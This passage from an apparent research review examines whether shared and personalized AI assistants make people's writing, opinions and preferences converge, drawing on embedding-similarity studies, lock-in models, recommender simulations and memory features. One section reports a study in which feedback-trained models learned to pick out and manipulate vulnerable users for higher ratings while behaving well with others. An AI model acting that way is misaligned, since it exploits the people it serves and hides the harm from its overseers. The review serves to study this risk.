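Diversity also depends on how many people use the AI. If a fraction *x* of people use it, two works chosen at random both come from users with probability *x*², both from non-users with probability (1 − *x*)², and one from each group otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues calculate overall diversity by weighting the average differences within and between the groups by these probabilities. Suppose the average difference is 0.5 between two works made without AI, 0.1 between two made with it, and 0.6 between one of each. Diversity is then 0.50 with no users, 0.52 when 20% of people use the AI, 0.45 at 50% and 0.10 at 100%. When few people use the AI, its style adds to the variety. A small trial could therefore find no loss of diversity, or even a gain, from a product that would greatly reduce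 diversity if everyone used it.

Authors in the first model also conform less when they value standing out. This effect may weaken if people let AI agents choose for them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which people differentiated themselves when the payoffs rewarded being different, but language models stayed as similar to one another as before.

### When convergence is useful

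If nobody values standing out (*v* = 0), the amount of conformity that authors choose for themselves is also best for the group, and the loss of diversity does them no harm. This is plausible for units of measurement, citation formats and the layout of computer code. People may even conform too little to such conventions, because one person's conformity also helps readers and colleagues, a benefit that the payoff formula leaves out. Readers may value variety as well, and Thejaswi and colleagues show that this would make the loss from conformity larger than their formulas predict. The balance can differ between features of the same text, since scientists gain from using the same units in all their papers but not from proposing the same hypothesis in all of them.

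In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the dangers of shared algorithms, at least in hiring. A shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs, so it needn't leave more people without one. It can also combine the judgments of several separate algorithms, and firms can profit by looking for good candidates it misses.

They think the most compelling objection is that a shared algorithm may explore too little. If it always favours the option with the best record so far, an option that does badly at first by chance may never be tried again. The same could happen with pooled feedback. If the first few people to see an unusual style of answer happen to dislike it, retraining may remove that style for everyone, including people who would have loved it. With several separately trained models, another model might still use the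 style and collect better ratings. A single developer could also keep testing answers it is unsure about, but some users would then get answers that currently look worse so that later users might get better ones.

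## Is there evidence that people who use the same models are becoming more alike?

A shared model can make its users more and more alike only if it gives different people similar answers and the people who use those answers produce more similar work. Some of that similarity must remain when they work without AI, and developers must then train on the changed behaviour in a way that increases the similarity. There is good evidence that models give similar answers and that people's work can converge while they use AI. The evidence on how much similarity remains afterwards is mixed, and the evidence that retraining increases it is weak.

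Most of the studies measure similarity between texts. Researchers convert each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the *cosine similarity* between two embeddings. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common.

### Similar answers from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, and in 79% of cases those 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, had an average similarity of 0.81 and used some of the same phrases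 to describe an iPhone case. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a page about wealth and success.

Pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection, mostly to different requests, scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues call this a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this reference is far too easy to exceed. Two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, so even answers written by two people would probably score well above 0.2.

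Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs in which models answered the same request with different ideas, such as the metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how the researchers separated the ideas, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Models do repeat ideas, but much of the high similarity comes from answering the same request. Similarity between different companies' models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about the same as for pairs with different ideas.

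Counting the ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so many human writers might do the same. The researchers tried to collect human answers to three requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use them as a baseline.

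Other studies do compare models with people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) brings together five datasets, and in every one the ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 were less varied than the human ideas, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) gave newer models descriptions of real participants and asked them to write metaphors as those people would. The most varied model in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was only 75% as diverse as people who wrote without AI. Making the models' choices more random narrowed the gap, but at the one setting that clearly narrowed it further, a seventh of the text was gibberish.

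Using models from several companies may not add much variety either. In *IDEAFix* (2026), models from different providers drew on a shared range of ideas even when prompts asked for novelty. Prompts still have some effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase.

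### Work produced with AI

In an early experiment with 293 participants, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that story ideas from GPT-4 made stories individually better but more like each other. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines this result with others in a meta-analysis of six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants. On average, using AI lowered the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The size of the effect varied widely between experiments, but the average still showed a clear drop in diversity whichever experiment the researchers left out.

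Where the common norm lies also matters, as it did in the model of two authors and a shared writing assistant. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 Indian and 58 American participants each wrote three short texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking for leave. The researchers randomly chose some people in each country to see suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

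The suggestions shifted the Indian participants' writing more than the Americans'. When only the Indian participants had suggestions, their texts moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American texts. When only the Americans had them, their texts moved 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian ones. The researchers also trained a simple program to guess the writer's country from the email alone. It was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Because the emails weren't about food or festivals, this drop suggests that the suggestions changed more than which foods or festivals people mentioned.

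These results are less certain than their tiny p-values imply. The main test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, but only 118 people wrote them. Each text belongs to dozens of pairs, so one unusual writer affects many comparisons.

Dong and Yakura looked at which part of the work becomes more alike. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors and short explanations of them. Some worked without AI, some received AI suggestions for both parts, and some thought of the metaphor themselves and used AI only for the explanation. The table shows how similar a metaphor was, on average, to the centre of the others in its group, so higher numbers mean less diversity.

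| Writers | No AI | AI suggested the metaphor | AI helped only with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied them, and the extra variety from non-native speakers became too small to detect. When people supplied the metaphors, diversity hardly changed. But when the researchers compared the metaphors and explanations together, the texts in both AI groups were more alike than those written without AI. AI help with the explanations left the ideas diverse but made the writing style more similar.

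Independent evaluators rated writers who received AI ideas as more creative. Individual writers therefore had a reason to use AI ideas even though doing so was worse for the group, as in the earlier model of writers and a shared norm.

### When AI does not make work more alike

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no convergence. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI. The share of text that a detection program flagged as AI-generated was 22 percentage points higher in the AI group. Yet the average similarity between essays rose by only 0.003, from 0.788, which was not statistically significant.

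The students' task may explain much of this. Students with the same topic could all read the same introductory text, and similarity was already high without AI, so the essays had less room to converge. About 30% of the students who could use AI didn't, and those who did used it more often to explain concepts than to draft text. Contractor and Reyes also suggest that open-ended essay questions allow more valid answers than the tasks in other experiments. This explanation is less convincing, because those tasks included writing stories and metaphors, which are also open-ended.

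An assistant can even increase variety if it draws ideas out of people. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants refined their ideas with a language model that asked them questions, and the refined ideas were more diverse than the initial ones. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* by Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,875 essays written by people, by AI, or by both under three prompting strategies. AI help improved the essays and made their structure more alike, but how much more alike depended on the prompting strategy. It is therefore hard to predict an assistant's effect from the similarity of its answers alone, since people can copy an answer, argue with it, or use the assistant only to check their spelling.

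### What remains without AI

Speech is better evidence than published writing of whether people themselves have changed, because some published writing comes directly from a model. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found that words typical of language models had become more frequent in both. But speakers often prepare such talks in advance, perhaps with AI.

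Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied podcasts. They trained a program to recognise unscripted speech and used it to select 824,634 episodes, totalling about 737,000 hours. For each word ChatGPT favoured, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. They used this mix to estimate how often people would have used the word without ChatGPT.

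In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to 44% above its control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. After mid-2024, as people came to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing and newer GPT models used it less, it fell to 15% below its control in these podcasts. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

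A preregistered experiment with 496 people tested whether they would pick up a chatbot's choice of words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the pattern. The researchers assigned the synonyms at random, so the chatbot caused the difference. The experiment lasted only minutes, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

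Neither result measures whether people became more alike. The podcast study shows that many speakers moved in the same direction, but a rare word that becomes more common can make speech more varied at first. If 1% of episodes contain a certain word, there is a 1.98% chance that only one of two randomly chosen episodes contains it. If the share of episodes with the word rises by 44%, to 1.44%, that chance rises to 2.84%. It would begin to fall only once more than half of the episodes contained the word. To detect homogenization, researchers would have to compare the whole vocabularies of different speakers before and after the release.

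Experiments that do measure similarity after people stop using AI have had mixed results. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), people used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. When they worked without it on days 7 and 30, their answers were still less varied than a control group's. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports that people produced less varied sets of ideas both while using strategies generated by a language model and afterward. But Contractor and Reyes again found almost no effect on similarity when their students wrote a second essay without AI a week later. One study session may be too short to form a habit, and students who use AI mainly for explanations have little reason to copy its ideas later.

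### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, tried to connect these effects to retraining. They use *lock-in* to mean that one belief becomes and stays dominant while alternatives become marginal or disappear. They suggest that a model learns people's beliefs and repeats them with authority, people become more confident in them, and the model then learns them again from those people.

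In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number, for instance the average benefit of a medicine. In each round, everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement. Confidence is the *precision* of an estimate, meaning 1 divided by its variance, so each independent measurement adds the same amount. Everyone then combines their own measurements with what they hear from others:

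user's next confidence = user's own evidence + λ₂ × AI's current confidence

AI's next confidence = AI's own evidence + (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × each user's current confidence.

The number λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI, and λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value. Users mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same measurement again each time it goes round the loop.

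Substituting one equation into the other shows that a user's confidence comes back after two rounds multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last. New measurements eventually outweigh the echoes, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If the product is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so new measurements can't correct the early errors. Qiu and colleagues proved that the threshold is exactly

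(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both trust values rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21. After 100 rounds, a user's initial confidence has come back to them about 14,000 times as strong (1.21⁵⁰), while the evidence from their own measurements has grown only 100-fold.

### Does a large population guarantee lock-in?

The threshold seems easy to reach for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users only if the AI's trust in each user stays the same as more users join. When a developer pools feedback, each of *N* equal contributors usually has a weight of about 1/*N*. If λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users cancels and the product is λ₂. The table assumes that users' trust in the AI is 0.5.

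| Number of users | Product if λ₁ stays at 0.1 | Product if λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 0.5 |

With the second rule, lock-in requires λ₂ above 1, which means that users consider the AI's estimate more reliable than it claims to be. The threshold is lower if the AI gives all users together more weight than one person. If it treats their pooled opinion as worth ten people's evidence, for example, the threshold falls to 0.1. Lock-in therefore depends on how much more confident the AI becomes by hearing from many people, and how much of that confidence its users adopt. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that large groups don't automatically meet the condition, since people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. Nobody appears to have estimated these quantities for a real chatbot.

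The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong a locked-in belief would be. The early estimates already combine many measurements, and if people's errors are independent, the average of 100 measurements is typically off by only a tenth as much as a single one. Serious errors are more likely if most users start with the same misconception or if the AI introduces one.

Everyone in this model is estimating the same number, so they come to agree even without lock-in. Below the threshold, they agree on the true value. A loss of diversity could therefore mean that people are trapped in an error or that they are learning. The model also doesn't apply directly to tastes, because there is no true value for how formal an email should be.

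### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation that used conversations instead of formulas. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, simulated 100 people, who each started with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. The four topics included falling populations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In each round, another copy of GPT-4.1-Nano acted as an authority, reading everyone's statements and announcing a combined view. The simulated people consulted this authority and updated their opinions according to an instruction such as "high trust". A stronger model then rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

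Qiu and colleagues found that the groups converged on extreme views in all eight runs. Diversity fell on all four topics, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg debate, opinions began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was close to 0.9.

The simulation shows that a trusted summary can spread one opinion through a group, but its set-up made this outcome likely. The simulated people had no friends, no news and no new evidence, and the researchers told them to consult the authority every time. The same small model played everyone, so its biases may have determined where the group ended up. An authority that only averaged the opinions would have kept the Ginsburg group near 0.5, so something else must have moved it to 0.9.

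### Real conversations around GPT updates

The last part of the study uses WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Seegmiller and Preum also analysed. It contains about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users of a website that offered access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts from them and arranged these in a hierarchy from broad to specific. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

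Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, is based on the size of the smallest branch of a concept tree that contains two concepts picked at random from users' messages. Diversity is close to 1 when these branches are usually large, meaning the concepts are mostly unrelated, and 0 when all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that two concepts typically share a branch of only 1,000.

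The researchers tested whether diversity fell over the year and whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new model version. The second test, a *regression kink design*, looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend at exactly the date of a switch is some evidence that the switch caused it.

| Test on value-laden concepts | Direction of the main measure | p-value |
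|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 users' messages over the year | Down | Below 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo users' messages over the year | Up | Below 0.05 |
| Trend after a GPT-4 version switch | Down | Below 0.05 |
| Trend after each of two GPT-3.5 Turbo switches | Down | Below 0.05 |
| The same heavy users after version switches | Down | 0.07 |

The increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicts a general loss of diversity, and it also appeared on two of the other five measures. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some users may learn to explore more of what a model can do. But when they included concepts of every kind, the main measure fell for both models. Topic variety, one alternative measure, increased after the second GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06). Even a small change can be significant in such a big dataset, so a low p-value doesn't mean that a change is large.

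The mix of users could also have changed. Suppose two groups discuss different things, and the average difference between two messages is 0.6 within either group and 0.8 between the groups. If each group writes half of the messages, the overall average is 0.70. If one group grows to 80% of the messages, the average falls to 0.66, although nobody has changed. A new model version can attract a different group quickly, so the mix may not change as gradually as the kink design assumes. This is a realistic concern because Seegmiller and Preum found that WildChat prompts differ much more between regions than between periods.

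Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out a change in who uses the service by following the most active 1% of users and controlling for each person's identity, the time, the language and other factors. All six measures fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). This is the most persuasive part of the analysis because it looks at changes within the same person, though these could still reflect a change in what that person uses the service for.

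A new model version can also change users' messages without any training on user data, because a model that gives narrower answers will get narrower follow-up questions. The switch dates don't separate this effect from retraining. WildChat users also reached the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and OpenAI doesn't train on API data by default. Qiu and colleagues accept that GPT may not have learned from these conversations, so they assume that ChatGPT users in general behaved similarly.

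The researchers call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments. The WildChat results are compatible with a feedback loop, but establishing one would require a trial like the one with separately retrained cohorts.

### Style, opinions and preferences

In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) distinguish diversity of language from diversity of perspectives and of reasoning. They cite signs that style is becoming more uniform on Reddit and in scientific papers. Most of the direct evidence concerns language. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which writing became more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same, so people can start to sound alike without agreeing about more.

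There is less evidence about opinions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a language model. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among people who let the model write much of the text. But only 27 people used it that heavily, and they chose to, perhaps because they cared less about the question from the start. A neutral essay also doesn't prove that its author has a neutral opinion.

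Another part of the study avoids the problem of who chooses to use AI. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in one direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the country was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages. If many people accept such edits, their published positions could become more alike while their private opinions remain different.

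The persuasion experiments discussed earlier measure private opinions, but they mostly report how far the average moved, not whether people ended up closer together. The WildChat analysis records which moral, political or religious concepts people mention, not whether they agree, so two users who argue opposite sides of the same issue can look very similar.

The most important question for pooled feedback is whether people's preferences between answers are converging, because those preferences determine the ratings. The closest result here is about single words. After the picture game in Yakura and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to choose directly between the two synonyms picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time.

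Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and the judges often disagreed about which answer was better. Similar answers from the models therefore hadn't produced uniform tastes among these judges. But the study measured preferences only once, so we can't tell from it whether people had disagreed even more a few years earlier. Researchers could test whether sharing an assistant makes preferences converge by randomly assigning people to different assistants for several months and asking them to judge the same pairs of answers before and after. If it does, people who used the same assistant should agree more than before, and more than people who used different ones.

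## Does personalization trade homogenization for steering people one by one?

If sharing a model makes people more alike, giving each person a different assistant might preserve variety. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writers, more variety survived the more each personal model learned from its own user. But their model kept every writer's preferred style fixed. If preferences can change, personalization may also lead to *individual capture*, a loop in which a system adapts to one person and draws that person's preferences toward ones it serves well.

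Suppose five users want a warmth of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A pooled loop might move all their preferences to 0.5, an average movement of 0.12. With personal assistants, four users' preferences might stay the same while the first user's moves from 0.3 to 0.9. The average movement is again 0.12, but one person accounts for all of it, and the group has become slightly more varied. A measure of homogenization would miss the second case, and the average movement can't distinguish it from the first.

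### Smaller echo chambers

Qiu and colleagues expect any lock-in from chatbots to affect the whole group of users, because developers still train language models mostly on the preferences of all users together, whereas a recommender system optimizes its suggestions for each user. They argue that personalizing the models would only replace the collective echo chamber with a small one for each user.

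Their lock-in condition supports this only partly. With trust of 0.5 in both directions, the product of the number of users and the two trust values is 25 for 100 users and 0.25 for one. The threshold is 1, so only the group locks in. But if the developer gives each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, and a personal assistant gives its one user a weight of 1, splitting up the group makes no difference.

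Personalization changes the likely error. A feedback loop with one person amplifies that person's early mistakes, which averaging across a group would reduce. These mistakes would point in different directions for different people, so average opinion could be roughly right while many individuals were confidently wrong.

Research on recommenders hasn't settled how serious these small echo chambers would be. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments, observational studies and simulations that found echo chambers, other studies with opposing results, and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion.

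### Why full personalization maximizes performative power

Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm's performative power is greatest when it can treat every person differently. As in the earlier example of applicants and a threshold, people raise their scores if acceptance is worth the effort. Suppose three users have scores of 1, 4.5 and 8, and each will raise their score by at most 1 unit to pass a threshold. The table shows how far each user moves.

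| Rule | User at 1 | User at 4.5 | User at 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| One threshold at 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| One threshold at 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Separate thresholds at 2, 5.5 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single threshold does not move the other two users because each has either already passed it or would have to go too far to reach it. No single threshold does better than 1/3, whereas separate thresholds move everyone as far as they are willing to go.

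The same proof works for any number of users and when the firm judges them on several features. Each person has a set of positions that are worth reaching in return for acceptance. The average distance to the furthest point in each person's set is therefore an upper limit on the firm's power. A firm that can recognise each user and use any rule it likes reaches this limit exactly, by accepting each person only at their furthest point, so that everyone goes there.

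Personalizing gives a firm less advantage over using one rule for everybody when people are already similar, and the most when they vary widely. With similar users at 1, 1.2 and 1.4, a single threshold at 2 moves them by 1, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.8. Separate thresholds raise that average only to 1.

Chatbot users don't usually have to qualify for anything, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but part of the argument does. Suppose a warmer model would move half of users by 0.2 and leave the rest alone, while a more formal model would do the reverse. Giving everyone the same model moves users by 0.1 on average, but a provider that chooses a model for each user can move them by 0.2 on average. In general, no single action applied to everyone can move people further on average than the most effective action for each person, as long as one person's treatment doesn't affect another's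 outcome.

The theorem also assumes that the firm is a monopoly and knows how each person will respond. A real provider has to learn those responses from limited data, and it may be able to steer people but never do so.

### Personalized recommenders that still make people alike

Personalization doesn't necessarily prevent homogenization, because a system can tailor its output to each user while learning from everyone's data. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) showed this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using a simulation of 100 users with fixed preferences. In each round, every user picked one item, influenced by how good it looked and how high the recommender had placed it. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as good as the top-ranked item to be picked over it.

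The researchers measured the similarity between two users as the number of items both had chosen, divided by the number at least one had chosen. Some similarity is desirable, since people with the same taste should often pick the same things, so the researchers compared each recommender with an ideal one that knew everyone's true preferences.

When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, then returned to its level. When the recommenders retrained every round, all except the one that ranked items at random made users more alike than the ideal system did. This excess similarity grew with further rounds, without a matching gain in how much users valued their choices. Users who got less value than they would have from the ideal system also tended to resemble their nearest neighbour more.

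Similarity between users seemed to rise more when a recommender relied more on other people's choices. Among randomly paired users, it rose most with a recommender that showed everybody the most popular items. It rose less with *matrix factorization*, which gives each user a separate vector of numbers but learns all the vectors from one shared table of choices. It rose least with a recommender that matched item attributes to each user's profile, though still more than with the ideal.

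*T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating the social effects of recommenders, later rebuilt this model with the same comparison between single and repeated training. People's tastes stay fixed in the model, so it can explain how their choices converge but not whether their preferences would follow. Chaney and colleagues also tried reweighting the data to correct for what the recommender had shown people. In a preliminary test with repeated training, this reduced the excess similarity and raised the value users got.

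### When people move but the distribution doesn't

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, studied the opposite arrangement, a recommender that learns from each user separately. Opinions can change in their model:

next opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation.

The recommender observes only a reward, not the user's opinion. The reward is higher the closer the recommendation is to that opinion. The recommender repeats whichever recommendation has earned the highest reward so far and tries a random one at fixed intervals.

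If α = 0.1, β = 0.7 and the recommender keeps repeating its first random choice, the user's opinion settles at one third of the original opinion plus two thirds of the recommendation, because α/(1 − β) = 1/3. In this simple case of individual capture, the distance between the user's opinion and the recommendation shrinks to a third of what it was, so the reward goes up although the recommender has learned nothing about the user.

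The next table applies the model to a population whose opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the first row, included for comparison, everyone sees the same thing. In the other two rows, the random items have the same spread as the original opinions.

| What people see | Average movement | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The average opinion, for everyone | 0.53 | 0.33 |
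| One random item per person, repeated forever | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A new random item per person in every round | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Repeating a different item to each person moves people furthest but preserves much more of the spread than showing everybody the same thing. If people had no attachment to their original opinions (α = 0), the spread in the second row would return to exactly 1, even though the average person had moved by 1.13. People who see something new in every round end up with similar opinions, because each person settles near the average of what they have seen, and these averages are similar for everyone.

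Lanzetti and colleagues found the same mismatch in simulations where the recommender sometimes experimented. When people were only weakly attached to their original opinions, the settings that moved individuals most changed the overall distribution least. The mismatch faded as attachment grew. The mismatch also depends on recommendations being distributed roughly as opinions are, since recommendations concentrated at one end would shift the whole population.

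A survey that questions different people each year could therefore show a stable mix of opinions even while a recommender changed which people held which views. Detecting this requires surveying the same people repeatedly. The researchers' model doesn't cover the kind of pooling in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, because they left for future work recommenders that learn from similar users.

### Different treatment from the same weights

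A shared model can treat people differently even without a profile of each user, because its answers depend on the text it receives. Pooled training can teach it to make exceptions for any group it can recognise from how the group's members write or what they mention.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that treating some users differently can be harmful. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them to get better ratings, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

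A calculation shows why training on average ratings can lead to this. Suppose some behaviour raises the ratings of 2% of users by 0.5 and lowers everyone else's by 0.2. If the model behaves this way with everybody, the average rating falls by 0.186. If it does so only with the 2% who like it, the average rises by 0.01. Training therefore favours limiting the behaviour to that 2% as soon as the model can tell the groups apart. The small gain would look harmless in an A/B test that reported only averages.

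Making exceptions can also help a minority. The college-application chatbot described earlier could serve both groups by mentioning the Pell Grant only to students who say money is tight. Whether an exception helps or harms a group depends on whether the group's ratings reflect its interests.

Later research has tested deployed models and real feedback, though not this exact question. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests, models that followed each user's leaning showed that one set of weights can give different people opposite advice. The uneven rise in hearts in Meta's experiment suggests that pooled feedback affects some kinds of use more than others. Neither result shows that a deployed assistant has learned to exploit a vulnerable group. To check for this, a developer would have to test the model's behaviour separately for each group it might distinguish, including groups nobody has thought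 to name.

### How personal are assistants in late 2026?

Most personalization in the large consumer assistants works through memory. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, when ChatGPT's memory feature launched in April 2024, it could save only individual facts, usually when a user asked it to. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it began releasing a much more capable version. This version combines many conversations into a set of memories, keeps them up to date and supplies them to the model as context. Paying users in the United States got it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to free users within weeks.

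In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks ChatGPT for help with a trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests a standard tour of famous sights, neighbourhoods and food halls. With memory, it plans the trip around wildlife photography and quiet restaurants, and advises against packing in the usual sights. The second plan suits the user better but offers fewer chances to discover a new interest.

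*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Gemini sorts its memories of a user into categories such as work, relationships and preferences. Users can correct or delete entries and view a history of changes. Google officially limits this summary to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. In September, MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) reported that users can also import memories and chats from other chatbots. A profile built with one assistant can therefore keep shaping another's answers.

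Researchers are developing systems that learn each person's preferences more directly. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested a tutor with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. Each style is a fixed prompt for the same language model. For every question, the system shows answers in two styles and records which one the student picks. For a new student, it starts with a range of likely preferences learned from earlier students, then adjusts to the new student's choices over 24 questions.

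The researchers scored the system on a scale where 0 meant picking styles at random and 100 meant always showing the student's two best styles. On students and topics they hadn't used in development, it scored 44 to 48. A reference system that knew the best settings for each student in advance would have scored a little under twice as much. A language model played all the students, and their preferences stayed fixed during a session, so the experiment can't show whether such a tutor changes what students want.

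The method combines pooled and personal learning. At the first question, the system has only other people's choices to use, so a student with unusual tastes may have to reject several popular styles. Having only six styles also limits how far the system can adapt to anyone's tastes or steer them. Other approaches that Puech and colleagues review, including reward models for individual users, have fewer such limits.

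### Can memory close the loop on its own?

Memory can create a feedback loop around one person without retraining, even if all users share the same weights. The assistant's answers influence what the person says and wants, the conversation changes the assistant's saved notes about them, and the notes change later answers. The weights still determine what goes into the notes and how the assistant responds to them, and the developer may have trained those weights on pooled feedback.

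Whether the loop carries anyone away depends on what the assistant does with the notes. If it delivers exactly the style that the person wants, it gives them no reason to change. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that

answer = (1 − *w*) × default + *w* × recorded preference + overshoot.

The weight *w* measures how much the assistant relies on its notes, which we assume are always accurate. The overshoot is a small amount of extra warmth, perhaps because people in the pool give higher ratings to answers that are slightly warmer than they say they want. In each round, a user's preference moves 25% of the way towards the answer and 5% of the way back to where it started. In our example, two users start at 0.4 and 0.6, the default is 0.5 and the overshoot is 0.05.

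| Weight on notes | First user ends at | Second user ends at | Gap | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

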